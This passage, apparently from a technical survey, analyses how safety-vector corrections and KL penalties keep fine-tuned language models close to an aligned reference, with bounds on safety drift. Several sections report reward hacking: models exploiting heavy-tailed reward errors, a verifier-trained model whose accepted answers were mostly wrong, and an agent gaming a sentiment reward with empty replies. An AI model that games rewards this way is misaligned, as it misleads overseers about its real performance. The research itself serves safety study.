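| Task and model | Task score, fine-tuned | Task score, RESTA | Task score, LSSF | Refusals, fine-tuned | Refusals, RESTA | Refusals, LSSF |
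|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting questions, Qwen2.5-7B | 68 | 63 | 68 | 20% | 94% | 100% |
| Sorting questions, Llama-3.1-8B | 63 | 25 | 64 | 4% | 33% | 100% |
| Medical answers (BLEU), Qwen2.5-7B | 44 | 34 | 42 | 21% | 99% | 99% |
| Medical answers (BLEU), Llama-3.1-8B | 44 | 18 | 42 | 11% | 91% | 99% |

In this comparison, RESTA used k = 1, which is the full unfiltered vector. With LSSF's main direction scaled by 1.5, Qwen models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters all refused at least 98% of the harmful requests in the same benchmark.

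As with Lisa, a model with a near-perfect safety score can still refuse harmless requests. Averaging with α between 0 and 1 can't move the weights past the reference, but adding a safety vector can. In *Safety at One Shot* (2026), a Llama-2 model fine-tuned on database queries and 100 harmful examples gave almost no harmful answers once the correction's coefficient passed 0.8. Above 1.2, the model began refusing harmless requests and its task performance fell quickly. The best range was about 1.0 to 1.2. These values aren't comparable to EnchTable's 0.1 or LSSF's 1.5, since each coefficient multiplies a different vector.

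One coefficient doesn't suit every model either. *TRACE* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) applied RESTA at a range of strengths to two models, one trained on harmful data and the other on harmless dialogue summaries. Raising the shared strength increased the first model's share of safe answers from 10.5% to 74.4%, but cut the second model's summary score from 50.4% to 6.3%. EnchTable was less effective against severe drift. After full fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B on three purely harmful datasets, it restored safety completely for the smallest, which had 100 examples, but left only 16% and 10% of answers safe for the two larger ones.

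TRACE trains its correction instead of computing it as a difference. It simulates a damaging fine-tuning run and, at each stage, trains a small adapter to restore refusals while keeping performance on ordinary tasks. On the two models from the RESTA comparison, this one fixed correction gave 99.7% safe answers and left the summary score at 50.4%.

*You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) concludes instead that no single fixed direction can repair an arbitrary adapter. It trains a network to rewrite each adapter's weights individually, and finds that the network can meet its safety objective by moving every adapter to nearly the same point. This makes the adapters safe but removes the expertise they were trained for, much as setting w to 1 would. With an added component to limit this convergence, the method cut the success rate of harmful requests from about 70% to about 13% and kept about 88% of the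 adapters' knowledge.

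## KL penalties on how far the outputs move

A KL penalty anchors a model's output probabilities directly instead of through its weights. It takes more compute than a parameter penalty because the reference model must also score text during training. But a short calculation is enough to work out what an ideally trained model would do at any penalty strength.

### The best possible policy in reinforcement learning

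For a single prompt, let p(y) be the probability that the adapted model gives answer y, and p₀(y) the probability that the reference model gives it. Reinforcement learning with the usual reverse-KL penalty maximises

Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) log [p(y) / p₀(y)].

Taking −β outside the sum turns this into

−β Σ p(y) log [p(y) / (p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β))].

The product p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) is almost a probability distribution, except that it adds up to some number Z instead of 1. Dividing by Z gives

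p\*(y) = p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

and the objective becomes β log Z − β KL(p ‖ p\*). Z doesn't depend on the adapted model, and a KL divergence is never below zero, so the best possible model has p = p\*. Nathan Lambert, in *Regularization*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, goes through the same derivation.

Z cancels when we compare two answers a and b:

p\*(a)/p\*(b) = p₀(a)/p₀(b) × exp((r(a) − r(b))/β).

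Ideal training multiplies the reference model's odds between two answers by a factor that depends only on β and the difference in their rewards. Two answers that earn the same reward therefore keep the same relative odds at any β. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) points this out and treats it as a flaw, because rare correct solutions never catch up with common ones. But it is an advantage for preserving values. Suppose the reward checks only the final number in a maths answer, and the reference model admits to guessing in 90% of the answers where it guessed correctly. Ideal training keeps that rate at 90%.

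Without a KL penalty, nothing favours the reference model's relative probabilities. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that with rewards of 0 and 1, a model that always repeats one correct answer scores as well as one that keeps the reference model's full variety of correct answers. As β approaches zero, p\* approaches the reference distribution restricted to correct answers. But a real network often can't represent that distribution exactly, and a very small β then favours networks that concentrate on a few answers. In Dymetman's toy model, where 9 of the 27 possible outputs are correct, training with β = 0.1 put 97% of the probability on a single output.

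### The penalty as Bayesian updating

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) explains that the formula for p\* has the form of Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the likelihood. If we subtract a constant from all the rewards so that none is above zero, p\* doesn't change, and exp(r/β) lies between 0 and 1. We can then treat exp(r/β) as the probability that a judge accepts the answer. We could sample from p\* without any training by drawing answers from the reference model and keeping only those the judge accepts. Reinforcement learning trains a network to produce such answers directly.

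A ridge penalty also expresses a prior, but over weights instead of answers. In the KL penalty, β sets how much evidence a unit of reward provides. With β = 0.1, a reward difference of 1 counts as evidence of about 22,000 to 1. With a large β, the same difference is weak evidence, so the update is modest. In ridge regression with a fixed λ, more data eventually outweigh the prior, but in reinforcement learning, more training only brings the model closer to the same p\*, as long as the reward and β stay fixed.

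This interpretation explains the form of the penalty but not how large β should be. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that it offers limited guidance on such choices. It also assumes the reward is correct, so if a reward model slightly prefers flattery, its scores count as evidence for flattery.

The formula for p\* describes fully converged training, but many runs stop well before that. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites an experiment in which an explicit KL penalty did little more than early stopping does. At the same KL distance from the reference, models trained with the penalty scored higher on the measured reward but no higher on the true reward that measure was meant to represent.

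### Why one β can permit one task and block another

Suppose training gives a reward of 1 for a new answer and 0 for the old one. The odds of the new answer are then the reference odds times exp(1/β), which gives the following probabilities at the optimum:

| Reference probability of the new answer | β = 0.5 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 45% | 94% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
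| 1 in 1,000 | 0.7% | 13% | 96% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0007% | 0.015% | 2% | 99.8% |

With β = 0.1, a model can learn an answer that the reference gives once in a thousand attempts, but can barely learn one that the reference gives once in a million. Moving all the probability to an answer with reference probability p₀ produces a KL divergence of log(1/p₀), which is 6.9 for the more common answer and 13.8 for the rarer one. Multiplying by β gives penalties of 0.69 and 1.38. The reward of 1 exceeds the first penalty but not the second. Similarly, in the two-coordinate model, a shared pull did the most harm on tasks that need the most movement.

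A suitable β depends on the reference model's total probability of giving any of the equally rewarded answers. Any particular long proof is extremely improbable, but what matters for β is how often the reference model solves the problem. Dymetman rearranges the formula to find the β that gives a chosen success rate. To reach 90%, β should be 0.23 if the reference model succeeds 10% of the time and 0.45 if it succeeds 50% of the time. He argues that the success rate is a more meaningful setting than β, whose effect depends heavily on the reference model.

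The same arithmetic applies to bad behaviour that earns reward. With β = 0.147, a skill that appears in 1% of the reference model's answers rises to 90%. Equally rewarded bad behaviour rises to 47% if it appears in one in a thousand of the reference model's answers, but only to 0.09% if it appears in one in a million. A KL penalty can therefore hold back bad behaviour while letting a skill grow if the bad behaviour is much rarer in the reference model, but it gives little protection against bad behaviour that is already fairly common there.

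Sampling is another obstacle to reinforcing very rare answers, good or bad. Reinforcement learning can reward only answers the model produces, and an answer with a probability of one in a million has less than a 10% chance of appearing in 100,000 samples.

### The mixture in supervised training

In supervised fine-tuning, let d(y) be the share of the training examples for a prompt that give answer y. With a forward-KL penalty, the loss is

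−Σ d(y) log p(y) + λ Σ p₀(y) log [p₀(y) / p(y)].

Collecting the terms that contain log p(y) gives

−(1 + λ) Σ q(y) log p(y) + constant, where q(y) = [d(y) + λp₀(y)] / (1 + λ).

This is the supervised loss, multiplied by 1 + λ, for a dataset whose answers follow q instead of d. As Lambert explains, minimising the supervised loss is the same as minimising the forward KL from the data to the model, so the best possible model matches its training distribution. Here that distribution is q, a mixture of the data and the reference model.

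The penalty is therefore shrinkage in probability space, with w = λ/(1 + λ). A λ of 0.25 gives w = 0.2, and a λ of 1 gives w = 0.5. It has the same effect as adding λ of the reference model's own answers to the dataset for each real example. If the task loss and the penalty cover the same prompts and use the same averaging, this λ has a fixed meaning, unlike the λ on a distance between weights.

If the data always give the new answer and the reference model almost never does, a λ of 0.1 gives the new answer a probability of 91% and leaves 9% for the old ones. This may not matter for a one-word answer, because the new answer remains the most probable for any λ below 1. In longer text, developers usually apply the penalty to each token (a word or part of a word). If a response has 20 tokens at which the reference model would almost certainly have chosen differently, sampling from the mixture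 follows the data at all 20 only about 15% of the time.

### Forward and reverse penalties compared

A reverse penalty in supervised training doesn't give such a simple mixture. With two possible answers and data that always give the new one, the log-odds of the new answer equal its log-odds in the reference model plus 1/(λp), where p is its final probability. Solving this numerically, and doing the same kind of calculation for a forward penalty in reinforcement learning, gives these probabilities for the new answer:

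| Training | Penalty | Reference probability 1 in 1,000 | Reference probability 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, β = 0.1 | Reverse | 96% | 2% |
| Reinforcement learning, β = 0.1 | Forward | 90% | 90% |
| Supervised, λ = 0.1 | Reverse | 97% | 69% |
| Supervised, λ = 0.1 | Forward | 91% | 91% |

Only the reverse penalties hold back the rarer answer more strongly than the more common one, because reverse KL depends on how improbable the new answer was in the reference model. In supervised training, even a reverse penalty can't completely block the training answer, because the task loss grows without limit as that answer's probability approaches zero. In reinforcement learning, the reward here is at most 1, so a large enough penalty outweighs it.

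*Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (2025) argues that reverse KL confines a model to what the reference model can already produce, and proposes forward KL to encourage exploration. The table supports this argument, but a forward penalty would also let a rewarded bad behaviour rise from one in a million to 90%. Reverse KL is therefore the better choice for protecting values against new bad behaviour, though it also blocks some new skills.

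A reverse KL penalty is weaker at preserving the range of answers the reference model gives. In the *ARMOR* (2026) experiments, raising β sharply reduced the reverse KL, but the forward KL fell much more slowly. The trained models kept to answers the reference model was likely to give, but stopped giving some of them. A penalty strong enough to lower both measures suppressed useful exploration as well as harmful changes.

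GX-Chen and colleagues show that in reinforcement learning, a model trained with either a reverse-KL or a forward-KL penalty can lose most of its variety. Textbooks often call reverse KL "mode-seeking", because it lets a model concentrate on one kind of answer, and forward KL "mass-covering", but these labels can mislead in this setting. The strength of the penalty and the scale of the rewards matter more than which KL is used. With a reverse-KL penalty and β = 0.001, a reward difference of 0.01 multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-reward answer by 22,000.

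### How developers compute the penalty

An exact KL divergence requires a sum over every possible response, which is far too many. Developers instead sample a response from the adapted model and compare the probabilities that the two models give it. The log-ratio for the whole response is the sum of log(p/p₀) over its tokens. This estimate, called K1, is correct on average but can be negative for a particular response. An alternative called K3 uses

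p₀/p − 1 − log(p₀/p)

for each token. It has the same average and is never negative. For a token with probability 0.25 in the adapted model and 0.5 in the reference, K1 is −0.69 and K3 is 0.31.

It also matters where the estimate enters the training objective. A developer can subtract it from the reward, so that training treats it as part of the response's score, or add it to the loss and differentiate it directly. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, work out what each combination does when the model trains on its own fresh samples:

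| Estimate | Subtracted from the reward | Added to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| K1 | Correct reverse-KL penalty; stable | No penalty on average, only noise; often unstable |
| K3 | Wrong gradient; training collapsed | Acts as a forward-KL penalty on each token; stable |

K1 in the loss has no average effect because differentiation holds the sampled response fixed, and the slope of log p averages to zero over a model's own samples. GRPO, a popular algorithm that samples a group of responses to each prompt and scores each one against the group average, puts K3 in the loss. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which set out this objective, writes the penalty as a reverse KL, but the resulting updates follow a forward KL on each token. For answers one token long, a β of 0.1 would let a one-in-a-million answer reach 90%, whereas the reverse KL would allow 2%.

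Shah and colleagues also compared the two stable versions on maths training. With β = 0.05, a Qwen2.5-7B model trained with K1 in the reward scored higher than one trained with K3 in the loss, by a relative 6% on maths problems and 19% on science questions. For a Llama model, the gains were 16% and 4%. Raising β lowered accuracy in both versions. The tests measured skills, so these results don't show which version preserves values better.

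### Why published coefficients are not comparable

The optimum depends on r/β, so multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. Standard GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group. With rewards of 0 and 1, the standard deviation is 0.5 when half the responses succeed and about 0.1 when 1% do, so relative to the original reward, the penalty has half its stated strength in the first case and about a tenth in the second. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) subtracts the group average without dividing by the standard deviation, so its β is not directly comparable to β in standard GRPO.

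Response length can make a much larger difference. *Abstention as an Action* (2026) sums the log-ratios over a response, while *CatalyticMLLM* (2026) averages them. For a response of 1,000 tokens, the sum is 1,000 times the average, so a developer who subtracts the average from the reward for the whole response needs a β 1,000 times larger to apply the same penalty. But *CatalyticMLLM* and *DeepSeekMath* also average the reward term over the tokens, which preserves the balance between reward and penalty within each response. Readers need the complete loss function to tell which case applies.

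The coefficient is also hard to interpret without knowing which model serves as the reference. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a β of 0.04 for small models trained from scratch, but measures the KL from the version of the model that generated the latest batch of answers. This penalty makes the model change more slowly but doesn't tie it to its starting point, much like the moving proximal term in Lisa. The same paper uses a β of 0.001 for a language model trained on maths problems.

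The choice of prompts also matters. Developers usually compute the penalty on the training prompts, though some methods add separate alignment prompts. A paper's formula may include a KL term that training didn't use. *DeepTool* (2026), for example, includes the term but sets its coefficient to 0.0.

### Current practice in training reasoning models

Lambert writes that a KL penalty is still the most popular way to regularise RLHF as of 2026. In RLHF, the reward comes from a model trained on human preferences, and without a penalty the fine-tuned model can learn to exploit the reward model's errors. Developers of reasoning models often use automatic checks instead, such as whether a maths answer is correct or a program passes its tests, and many have weakened or removed the penalty.

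Developers who weaken or drop the KL penalty cite performance and efficiency. Shah and colleagues report that the developers of DAPO, a 2025 training recipe, dropped it to allow more exploration and save memory. *DeepSeek-V3.2* keeps the penalty, with a correction to the K3 estimate, but reports that the best strength varies by domain and that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a large open model, removes the penalty from reasoning training "to accelerate RL improvement".

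Lambert says in *Lecture 10* of his post-training course that when agents are trained to use software tools, the main cause of failure is now drift from the model that generated the responses, not from the original reference. A task can take more than 20 turns, and the model in training may have changed by the time it finishes. The software that generates responses can also compute slightly different probabilities from the software that trains on them. Recipes therefore limit this mismatch directly. GLM-5's reasoning training, for example, ignores any token whose probability differs by more than a factor of two between the two programs.

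Lambert also describes a direct test of the penalty on *Tmax* (2026), a recipe for agents that work through the command line. A small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe sets β to zero. He adds that the Kimi K2 and K3 models trained with no KL penalty and no reference model, but *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) describes K2 as using a reference that the developers repeatedly update. On either account, no term pulls the model toward a fixed starting point.

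Removing the penalty doesn't always work. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training easily collapsed without it and that a β of just 0.0001 prevented this. In *ReToolSQL* (2026), a model learning to write database queries lost most of the variety in its outputs within 40 steps when β was zero, and its accuracy soon stopped improving. Starting with β = 0.005 and lowering it to zero by step 80 let accuracy keep rising. Shah and colleagues found that a β of 0.005 also stabilised training on responses from an outdated copy of the model. Coefficients this small would allow almost any rewarded change at the optimum, so the penalty probably helps by steadying the training process.

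Some developers now restore lost abilities at the end of training instead of protecting them throughout. GLM-5 is trained in separate stages for reasoning, agent tasks and general behaviour, and later stages can erode what earlier ones taught. In the last stage, the model answers prompts from the earlier stages, with the final model from each of those stages as a teacher. The training signal is the log-ratio of the teacher's probability to the model's own, which amounts to a reverse-KL penalty with no task reward. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes such a teacher as a memory of an earlier training stage.

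*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) combines specialist models in a similar way, by minimising a weighted sum of the reverse KLs to all of them. It compares probabilities over the whole vocabulary at each token, because estimates from single sampled tokens made training unstable. If two specialists with equal weights score the same prompt, the sum is smallest when the combined model's probabilities are proportional to the geometric mean of theirs. For example, if a coding specialist would comply with a harmful request half the time and a safety specialist once in a thousand times, the combined model would comply about 3% of the time. Minimising the forward KLs instead would average the two probabilities, giving 25%.

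None of the reasons for dropping the penalty involves a measurement of value drift. These recipes are also limited as evidence about anchoring because of the order of training. GLM-5 drops the penalty during reasoning training, before its general stage, which includes alignment with human style. A company that fine-tunes a finished, aligned model has no such later stage unless it adds one. If it copies a recipe with β = 0, it removes the only term in the objective that refers to the aligned model.

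## What a small KL divergence guarantees about safety

If a fine-tuned model stays within a small KL divergence of its reference on a prompt, an answer the reference almost never gives to that prompt can't become common, whatever the reward is. But the guarantee weakens quickly as outputs get longer, and it covers only the prompts on which someone measures the divergence.

### The limit on one bad event

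Sort all the possible answers to a prompt into two groups, bad and acceptable. The reference model gives a bad answer with probability b₀ and the adapted model with probability b. The reverse KL between the models is the divergence between these two yes-or-no distributions plus the average divergence within the groups. The second part is never negative, so

KL ≥ b log(b/b₀) + (1 − b) log[(1 − b)/(1 − b₀)].

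Solving for the largest b that satisfies this gives the worst case:

| Reference probability of the bad event | KL of 0.01 nats | 0.1 nats | 1 nat | 5 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 8.1% | 36% | no limit |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 3.7% | 22% | 80% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.16% | 1.2% | 9.5% | 41% |

A nat is the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms. No general bound can be tighter, because a model reaches these values if it raises the probability of every bad answer by the same factor and changes nothing else. For rare events, the limit is roughly (KL + 0.7)/log(1/b₀), where b₀ is the event's probability under the reference model. Because of the logarithm, the limit falls slowly as the event gets rarer. At 1 nat, making an event a thousand times rarer in the reference lowers the limit to a bit less than half.

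A forward KL guarantees less than a reverse KL of the same size. If the reference model has a 0.1% probability of a behavior, a forward KL of 0.1 nats allows the fine-tuned model a probability of up to 10%, and 1 nat allows up to 64%.

### Long outputs

The KL divergence for a whole response is the sum of the expected divergences at each token. At 0.01 nats per token, a 100-token answer has a total of 1 nat, which is enough to raise the probability of a bad answer from 0.1% to as much as 22%. A 700-token answer has a total of 7 nats. Since log(1/0.001) is 6.9, the adapted model could then give the bad answer every time without violating the bound. A reasoning model that writes 10,000 tokens would have to average 0.0001 nats per token to stay within 1 nat.

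A model may be safe even when the bound is too loose to guarantee it, because most of the divergence may come from harmless changes, such as a new format or longer reasoning. But the total divergence doesn't distinguish these changes from harmful ones.

Keeping the total KL divergence small can also stop the model from learning. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce that reasoning model, reports that when the developers of Skywork-OR1 tested a KL term, the divergence soon fell almost to zero and accuracy on competition maths levelled off. They therefore trained without the term.

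### Safety drift at the optimum

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, derive a more specific result for reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards. They divide a model's possible outputs into "paths", each with a fixed probability g of success and s of being safe. At the KL-regularised optimum, which reweights each path by exp(g/β), the change in average safety is

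Cov(s, exp(g/β)) / E[exp(g/β)],

where both the covariance and the average use the reference model's probabilities. The paper presents this as an upper bound on the size of the drift, but the proof shows that the two are equal.

Suppose a reference model solves a coding task half the time. If 90% of its working programs and all of its failing programs are secure, 95% are secure overall. With a very small β, ideal training leaves only working programs, so the share of secure programs falls to 90%. If working and failing programs had been equally secure, that share would not have changed. More generally, safety stays the same at any β if it is statistically independent of success.

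When independence fails, Cho and colleagues bound the drift by the square root of the chi-squared divergence,

χ²(p\* ‖ p₀) = Σ p\*(r)² / p₀(r) − 1,

where p\* is the optimum, p₀ is the reference and the sum runs over the paths r. This bound is often empty. If every path either always succeeds or always fails and β is tiny, χ² is 1/a − 1, where a is the reference model's success rate. The bound is 33 percentage points when a is 90%, and it excludes nothing once a is 50% or less.

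Subtracting the average safety before applying the same inequality tightens the bound by multiplying it by the standard deviation of safety in the reference. For a model that is safe 99.9% of the time and succeeds half the time, safety can fall by at most about 3 percentage points. The formula for the optimum gives an even tighter limit, because no path can become more than 1/a times as likely, where a is the reference's success rate. This limit allows more drift on harder tasks. A 0.1% event can reach at most 0.2% if the reference succeeds on half its attempts, but 10% if it succeeds on only 1%.

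Chi-squared divergence can also replace KL as the penalty. Raising an event's probability from 10% to 20% adds 0.04 nats of KL and 0.11 of χ². Raising it from one in a million to 1% adds only 0.08 nats of KL but 100 of χ². *Correlated Proxies* (2024) compared several penalties in five environments where training exploits a flawed reward, and χ² often gave better true performance than KL. However, χ² would penalize a new skill just as heavily if the reference almost never shows it.

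### Is safety independent of success?

Cho and colleagues argue that independence holds when the reward is zero outside the target task. Every answer to a harmful request would then get the same reward, so the best model would answer exactly as the reference does. But maths training includes no harmful requests, so neither the reward nor the penalty is applied to them.

On the training prompts, any value that affects success is probably not independent of it. For example, a model can pass a program's tests by writing a shortcut for them, and a model that admits it is stuck gets no reward. Cho and colleagues did not measure the covariance. They instead tested safety on harmful requests, where their theory predicts no change.

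One study compared six models trained by reinforcement learning and two trained by supervised fine-tuning, each with the model it started from. The tests used 1,418 harmful requests from five collections and two automatic judges, one that scored harmfulness from 0 to 4 and one that gave a yes-or-no verdict. In the pooled results, the share of harmful answers fell by 3.2 percentage points after reinforcement learning and rose by 24.8 points after supervised fine-tuning. The average harmfulness score fell by 0.02 in the first case and rose by 0.83 in the second.

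The pooled figure for reinforcement learning hides a difference between starting models. The following table gives the yes-or-no results on the largest collection, which has 1,000 requests, along with the KL coefficient used in training:

| Starting model | Training | Harmful before | Harmful after | KL coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RL, maths (REINFORCE++) | 62.6% | 38.0% | 0.0001 |
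| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RL, maths (SimpleRL-Zoo) | 62.6% | 52.6% | 0.0001 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RL, maths (SimpleRL-Zoo) | 26.1% | 28.2% | 0.0001 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RL, maths | 14.3% | 17.1% | 0.0001 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RL, code (Code-R1) | 14.3% | 14.9% | not stated |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RL, maths | 9.9% | 15.7% | 0.001 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised (OpenThinker) | 9.9% | 27.5% | none |
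| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised (s1.1) | 9.9% | 50.3% | none |

The overall fall in harmful answers comes entirely from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model that was giving harmful answers most of the time. Only the three "Instruct" models resemble an aligned reference, and their share of harmful answers rose by an average of 2.3 points across all five collections. The 5.8-point rise for the 32-billion-parameter model in the table is well outside sampling error, so the prediction of no drift is wrong for that model, though the drift is modest.

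That model also allows the fairest comparison between training methods, since both supervised models had the same starting point. Reinforcement learning did much less damage, but the model learned much less. Its accuracy on 500 maths problems rose from 81.6% to 82.2%, while the supervised models reached 93.2% and 91.6%. On a 30-problem competition, it solved one more problem than before, while the supervised models solved 12 and 14 more. The experiment can't show whether reinforcement learning did less damage because of the method or because the model learned less.

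It is also weak evidence for KL penalties. At least five of the six reinforcement-learned models were trained with one, according to the settings Cho and colleagues report for their own three models and *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) reports for two more. But the coefficients were so small that the penalty restricts almost nothing at the optimum. For the sixth model, the *Code-R1* project page (Liu and Zhang, 2025) gives no coefficient and names a different starting model, a long-context version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so the before-and-after comparison for that row may not be exact. Cho and colleagues varied the algorithm, model size and task, but never trained the same model with and without the penalty.

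### Prompts outside the penalty

The event bound and the formulas for the optimum apply to each prompt separately, but a real network uses the same weights for every prompt. Training on maths prompts can therefore change how the model responds to harmful requests, and a penalty computed on the maths prompts doesn't directly limit that change.

In a hypothetical network, one weight affects the responses to two prompts. On a maths prompt, training changes this weight and raises the log-odds of the rewarded answer by 1, which takes its probability from 50% to 73%, with a KL of 0.11. The same change raises the log-odds of complying with a harmful request by 6, which takes the probability of compliance from 0.1% to 29%, with a KL of 1.39. A developer who assumed that the KL was also 0.11 on the harmful request would expect a compliance probability of at most 4%.

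Even on the training prompts, the penalty applies only to the average divergence, so the model can still diverge substantially on a few of them. An average of 0.01 nats could consist of 1 nat on one prompt in a hundred and none on the rest.

A developer who wants a guarantee about refusals has to measure the KL on requests that call for refusal, using the adapted model's own answers. The event bound then holds for the average over those requests. It extends to similar requests to the extent that the measured set represents them.

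### Heavy-tailed errors in the reward

In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso show that a KL penalty can fail to limit the damage from a flawed reward when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed. Errors are heavy-tailed when their probability falls more slowly than any exponential as they get larger. They write the measured reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of an answer and X is the error.

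If the reference model's rewards are heavy-tailed, some policy has an average reward as high as we like and a KL as close to zero as we like. It gets there by making a few extremely high-scoring answers slightly more common. Suppose the reference's reward exceeds t with probability t⁻³, and a new policy raises that probability to 10/t:

| Threshold t | Answers above t, reference | Answers above t, new policy | KL |
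|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.1% | 0.02 |

The average reward rises by about 15 in every row, while the KL shrinks toward zero. With a light tail such as e⁻ᵗ, the KL for the same change would be nearly 10 nats at all three thresholds.

In the bottom row, 99.9% of answers come from the same distribution as before. If the high scores are errors, the model achieves an excellent measured reward without really improving. For a developer trying to preserve values, this is less catastrophic than the name suggests, because average behaviour hardly changes. But the one answer in a thousand that exploits the reward may be very harmful.

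The theorem shows that such policies exist, not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that, with a fixed β, both the reward and the KL would more likely keep growing. A bounded reward, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, rules the problem out. But bounding can also cause harm. If a trading agent gets the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one, it has no incentive to avoid the ruinous one.

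Tests for heavy tails in two open reward models gave results consistent with light tails. A search for high-scoring text found an answer so improbable that using it 1% of the time would increase the KL divergence by 13 nats and the average reward by only about 0.02.

Light-tailed error is not sufficient either. If the error is also independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty lets the true value of the optimum grow without limit. But real errors probably depend on true value. Kwa and colleagues suggest that this dependence explains why earlier experiments found true performance falling as the KL divergence grew.

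### A reference that imitates someone else

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) considers a reference model that is only an imitation of people whose behaviour the developer trusts. A small KL divergence from the imitator doesn't imply a small KL divergence from those people. If the imitator takes some action one time in a thousand that the people would never take, a fine-tuned model identical to the imitator has zero KL divergence from the imitator but infinite KL divergence from the people.

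Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which gives some weight to every computable hypothesis about the people it imitates, and more weight to simpler ones. One hypothesis is that they behave normally until some new kind of event occurs and then do whatever maximises the reward. Earlier data can't refute this, because it predicts normal behaviour until the event. If describing the switch takes 20 extra bits, the hypothesis gets about a millionth of the weight of the one in which they always behave normally. An agent can then switch to maximising reward and add only about 14 nats to its total KL divergence from the imitator, however long it continues. More training data helps extremely slowly, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

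No one can build this imitator, so the researchers tested part of the argument on a real model, Mixtral-8x7B. They trained an agent to write a teacher's lines in a conversation and rewarded it for positive sentiment in the student's replies. Mixtral wrote the student's lines and also served as the reference model. The agent had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for a 256-token conversation.

The agents learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns half the maximum reward. Once a conversation contains empty replies, Mixtral predicts more of them, so the agents used most of their KL budget on the first few and very little afterwards. An automatic judge preferred ordinary Mixtral conversations to the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time and to the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time. Longer conversations with the same total budget had at least as large a share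 of empty replies, even though the KL per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total KL instead of the average per token.

A developer who anchors to an aligned model because they trust it can reasonably disregard its accuracy as an imitator if they know how it behaves. But a KL divergence of 10 nats is enough for the fine-tuned model to show, in every conversation, a behaviour that the reference shows in only one of 22,000. Testing the reference on a few thousand conversations would probably miss that behaviour.

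Cohen and colleagues still prefer KL to total variation, another common distance. An agent optimising under a limit on total variation raises the probability only of actions that maximise the flawed reward, even when the reference is perfect. They propose keeping KL but using a more cautious reference, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the trusted people would give it, and uses the remaining probability to ask a human for help. If the true model is among the plausible ones, keeping the agent within a given KL of this reference also keeps it within that KL of the people themselves. There is no practical way to compute this reference yet.

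### Verifiers that accept wrong answers

A reward of 0 or 1 avoids heavy tails but can still be wrong. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies automatic checkers that accept every correct answer and also some incorrect ones, which the paper calls hacks. It assumes that the checker stays fixed and that training follows the exact gradient.

If training starts at the reference model with acceptance rate a, the KL cannot exceed (1 − a)/β, and the probability of a hack cannot change by more than √(KL/2). For a = 50% and β = 0.1, the KL limit is 5 nats, which puts the limit on the change in probability above 1, so it rules out nothing. Guaranteeing a KL of at most 0.1 nats with the first bound requires β = 5, and ideal training would then raise the acceptance rate only from 50% to 55%.

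These limits apply to the size of the change, not to whether it favors hacks or correct answers. Suppose two people disagree about every accepted answer, with one calling it correct and the other calling it a hack. The checker's rewards, the KL penalty and the updates are the same whoever is right. An update that reduces hacks according to one person reduces correct answers according to the other. So no method that uses only the training record can guarantee fewer hacks without losing correct answers.

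Moya and colleagues showed the problem with Qwen2-0.5B on a digit-replacement task. The checker tested only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with those digits right and the rest wrong. They first trained the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% hacks and 40% answers the checker would reject. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

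At the theoretical optimum with a KL penalty, correct answers and hacks would have stayed in roughly equal proportions because both earn the same reward. But in a network with shared weights, an update that makes correct answers more likely can increase the probability of hacks even more.

The impossibility result assumes that the developer knows nothing else about which answers are correct. A developer who knows more about the task can rule out some of the possible labellings. A small KL is also much more valuable when the reference rarely hacks. Moya and colleagues got more information by auditing accepted answers, and used it to push the model away from hacks. When they audited every accepted answer, 97.2% of test answers were correct, compared with 95.2% when they audited a random quarter of accepted answers.

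## Which measure of distance predicts forgetting

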